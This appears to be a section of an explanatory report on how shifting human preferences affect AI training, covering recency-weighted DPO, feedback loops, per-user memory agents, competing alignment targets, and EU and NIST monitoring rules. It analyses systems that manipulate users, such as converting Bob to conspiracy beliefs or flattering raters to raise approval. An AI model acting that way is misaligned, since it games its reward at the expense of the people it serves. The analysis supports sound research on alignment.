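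Comparisons don't need this correction, but they go out of date if people's preferences between answers change. Suppose 70% of raters used to prefer a warm answer to a plain one, and now only 40% do. If 80% of the comparisons are old, a reward model will estimate that 64% prefer the warm answer (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%), even though most now prefer the plain one.

Old labels can still be correct, though. For instance, Meta's older comparisons apparently didn't contradict the October batch, so discarding them would have wasted useful data.

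### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO) reduces the influence of old comparisons gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, adapt a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. NS-DPO minimizes

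$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}\right)$$

For prompt $x_i$, the rater preferred answer $a_i$ to $a_i'$. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\tau$ sets the scale of the implied reward. Training therefore makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

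The new part is the weight $\gamma^{T-t_i-1}$, where $t_i$ is the period of the comparison, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from ten periods earlier has a weight of 0.60, and one from fifty periods earlier has a weight of 0.08. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

In the example of warm and plain answers, suppose the data cover 100 equal periods and preferences changed 20 periods ago. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the new comparisons have 65% of the total weight, and the estimated preference for warmth falls from 64% to 51%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls to 44%, close to the true 40%. But the estimate then rests on less data. The 100 periods contain about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones at 0.95, and about 19 at 0.9.

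Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, a small language model, with artificial changes in preferences over 100 periods. In one test, one existing reward model labelled the older comparisons and another labelled the newer ones, and the team measured how well the trained model predicted the newer labels. When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, ordinary DPO largely learned the outdated preferences, and NS-DPO's accuracy was up to about 20 points higher. NS-DPO made little difference when the reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer of the pairs, and it did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences never changed.

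In another test, answers to survey questions moved gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

None of these tests used people whose preferences really changed, and accuracy at predicting labels doesn't show whether anyone would like the trained model's answers. A third set of tests switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the team used the known date of the switch to choose $\gamma$. A developer would have to estimate that date, for example with the change-point methods from the section on alarms.

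Another reason to discount old labels is that the facts may have changed, whether or not people's tastes have. The conference's plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of a question about how well language models do math, which had different right answers in 2020 and 2025.

### When recent labels reinforce the model's own influence

Recency weighting is risky when the model caused the shift, because the model has influenced the newest labels most. Suppose 55% of people prefer warm answers before an assistant's release. Suppose also that for every 10 points by which the reward model's estimate of this share exceeds 50%, the assistant becomes warmer and the share of users who prefer warmth rises by 8 points.

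A reward model that starts at 55% raises users' preference to 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 59%. If the developer retrains only on the newest comparisons, the next round raises it to 62.2%, and it settles at 75%. If half of the training data always comes from before the release, it settles at about 62%. The old comparisons limit the rise because they record what people wanted before using the assistant. Recency weighting would gradually remove them.

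Retraining more often doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that people whose preferences a system has changed may sincerely ask it to continue, so new feedback would confirm the change.

Before giving old comparisons less weight, a developer should check whether the new model versions caused the shift in preferences. If holdout users, who haven't used the new versions, show the same shift, the new versions probably didn't cause it and discounting the old comparisons is reasonable. If only users of the new versions show it, the developer should keep the old comparisons at full weight until someone decides whether the model should adopt the change.

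### Noticing that one person has changed their mind

An assistant that remembers each user's preferences faces the same problem on a smaller scale. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that keeps written notes on each user. The agent can ask a question before acting, and the user can correct it afterwards.

The team proves that an agent that asks questions only when it is unsure needs corrections when preferences switch. Suppose someone wants Coke for 40 days and Sprite for the next 60. The agent has a note about Coke, so it sees no reason to ask and brings the wrong drink 60 times. If the user corrects it after the first mistake, it makes only one. Without corrections, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but it grows only with the number of switches if the agent updates its notes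 after the first error following each switch. An agent that occasionally asked "Is it still Coke?" might also notice the switch, but the proof doesn't cover that strategy.

To detect when a user changes their mind, a language model checks whether each correction contains lasting information about them, such as "I like Sprite now" but not "thank you". If it does, the model writes a short note and looks for the most similar note in memory. If the two are similar enough, it merges them into an updated note. Otherwise, it adds the new one. The model also has to recognize exceptions, since someone who asks for tea when sleepy may still want Coke the rest of the time.

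The researchers tested this with language models playing users whose preferences changed halfway through. In household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions succeeded in 36% of cases after the change, compared with 45% for an agent with no memory. Agents that received corrections succeeded in about 70%. In online shopping, the agent that only asked questions succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 67% for one that only received corrections and 70% for one that used both.

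Simulated users reliably complain when the agent gets something wrong, but few real people do. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses a score for each answer instead, so the user doesn't have to explain what has changed. The system writes summaries of product reviews and compares each score with the user's past scores. If someone who usually gives 0.8 gives 0.5 to a summary about durability, the system puts less emphasis on durability next time. But a user who becomes stricter will score everything below their old average for a while, and the system could treat this as a change in interests. The tests of how well it adapts used mostly simulated feedback.

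### Which preference should count?

Detecting a change of mind doesn't settle whether to follow it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food anyway. The assistant could follow her current preference, which respects her right to change her mind, or her earlier one, which respects a commitment she made because she expected to be tempted. It could also follow what she would endorse on reflection, but someone has to determine what that is.

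Son and colleagues give recent feedback more weight, so their model follows people's current preferences. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a model follows a change should depend on its cause. They would have it follow changes that come from experience and reflection, but not those caused by fatigue. In their kidney study, some participants considered fewer features of the patients over time. These participants may have worked out their priorities or become tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

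Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers could give an AI system and find a problem with each.

| Whose preferences the system satisfies | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation can pay immediately |
| Those the person had at the start | It can prevent people from changing, or leave them unhappy with an old ambition |
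| Those the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still influence them badly |
| Those of each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| Those of the moment, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait can still win, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person's preferences |
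| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Few actions may pass |

An example shows how the first goal fails. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one he sees scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later video scores +100. Over three videos the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will choose to convert him. If the videos are scored only by his final preferences, all three score +100, and the system benefits from converting him even if it shows just one.

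Relying on Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the same approach can fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original preference would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

RLHF resembles the second goal because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them has already affected the preferences they use to judge it.

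The seventh goal covers preferences endorsed on reflection, which seem the most attractive target because they could rule out both Bob's conversion and Derek's misery. But a developer would have to guess what people would think after reflection, and could easily mistake its own values for theirs. Asking people directly is safer. After a few weeks away from the assistant, a user could see examples of how their choices have changed and say whether they want future answers to follow the new pattern. People can be wrong about themselves too, but this at least gives them a say in the decision.

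### When learning from an AI is a legitimate change

Some of the changes that an AI causes in feedback are worth adopting. For example, a user might learn from an assistant to ask for sources and then give a thumbs-down to answers without any. Approval falls, but the new ratings are better informed than the old ones. A developer who discarded the new ratings would train the next model to satisfy people who didn't yet know what to look for.

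Carroll and colleagues show that a case with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can describe a welcome change if the story behind it is different. So no formula that uses only people's ratings before and after a change can determine whether the change is legitimate.

How the change came about is better evidence. Learning to spot false claims gives people reasons they can check, while coming to need constant praise doesn't. A change also has more in its favor if people still endorse it after a break, knowing how it happened, and if it agrees with their earlier preferences. Users who now want sources would probably have agreed beforehand that accurate answers were better, whereas Bob would have objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

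In the example at the start of this section, the updates made users stricter about the saved answers. If users now reject those answers because they notice real mistakes, the developer should adopt the higher standard. If they reject them because they contain too few compliments, training on the new ratings would only strengthen a preference that the updates created.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) regulates feedback loops mainly in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout the systems' lifetime,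 under a documented monitoring plan. According to Recital 155 (AI Act Explorer), this monitoring should help providers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just by collecting thumbs ratings, so many assistants will fall outside both articles. It is also unclear whether "biased outputs" would include answers that gradually teach users to like flattery.

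In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), for which it held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attacks, follows the rules and benefits society. They found that validated methods are still at an early stage, and list detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI among the open challenges. They also leave open how often developers should monitor a system and how much of the work should fall on its users.
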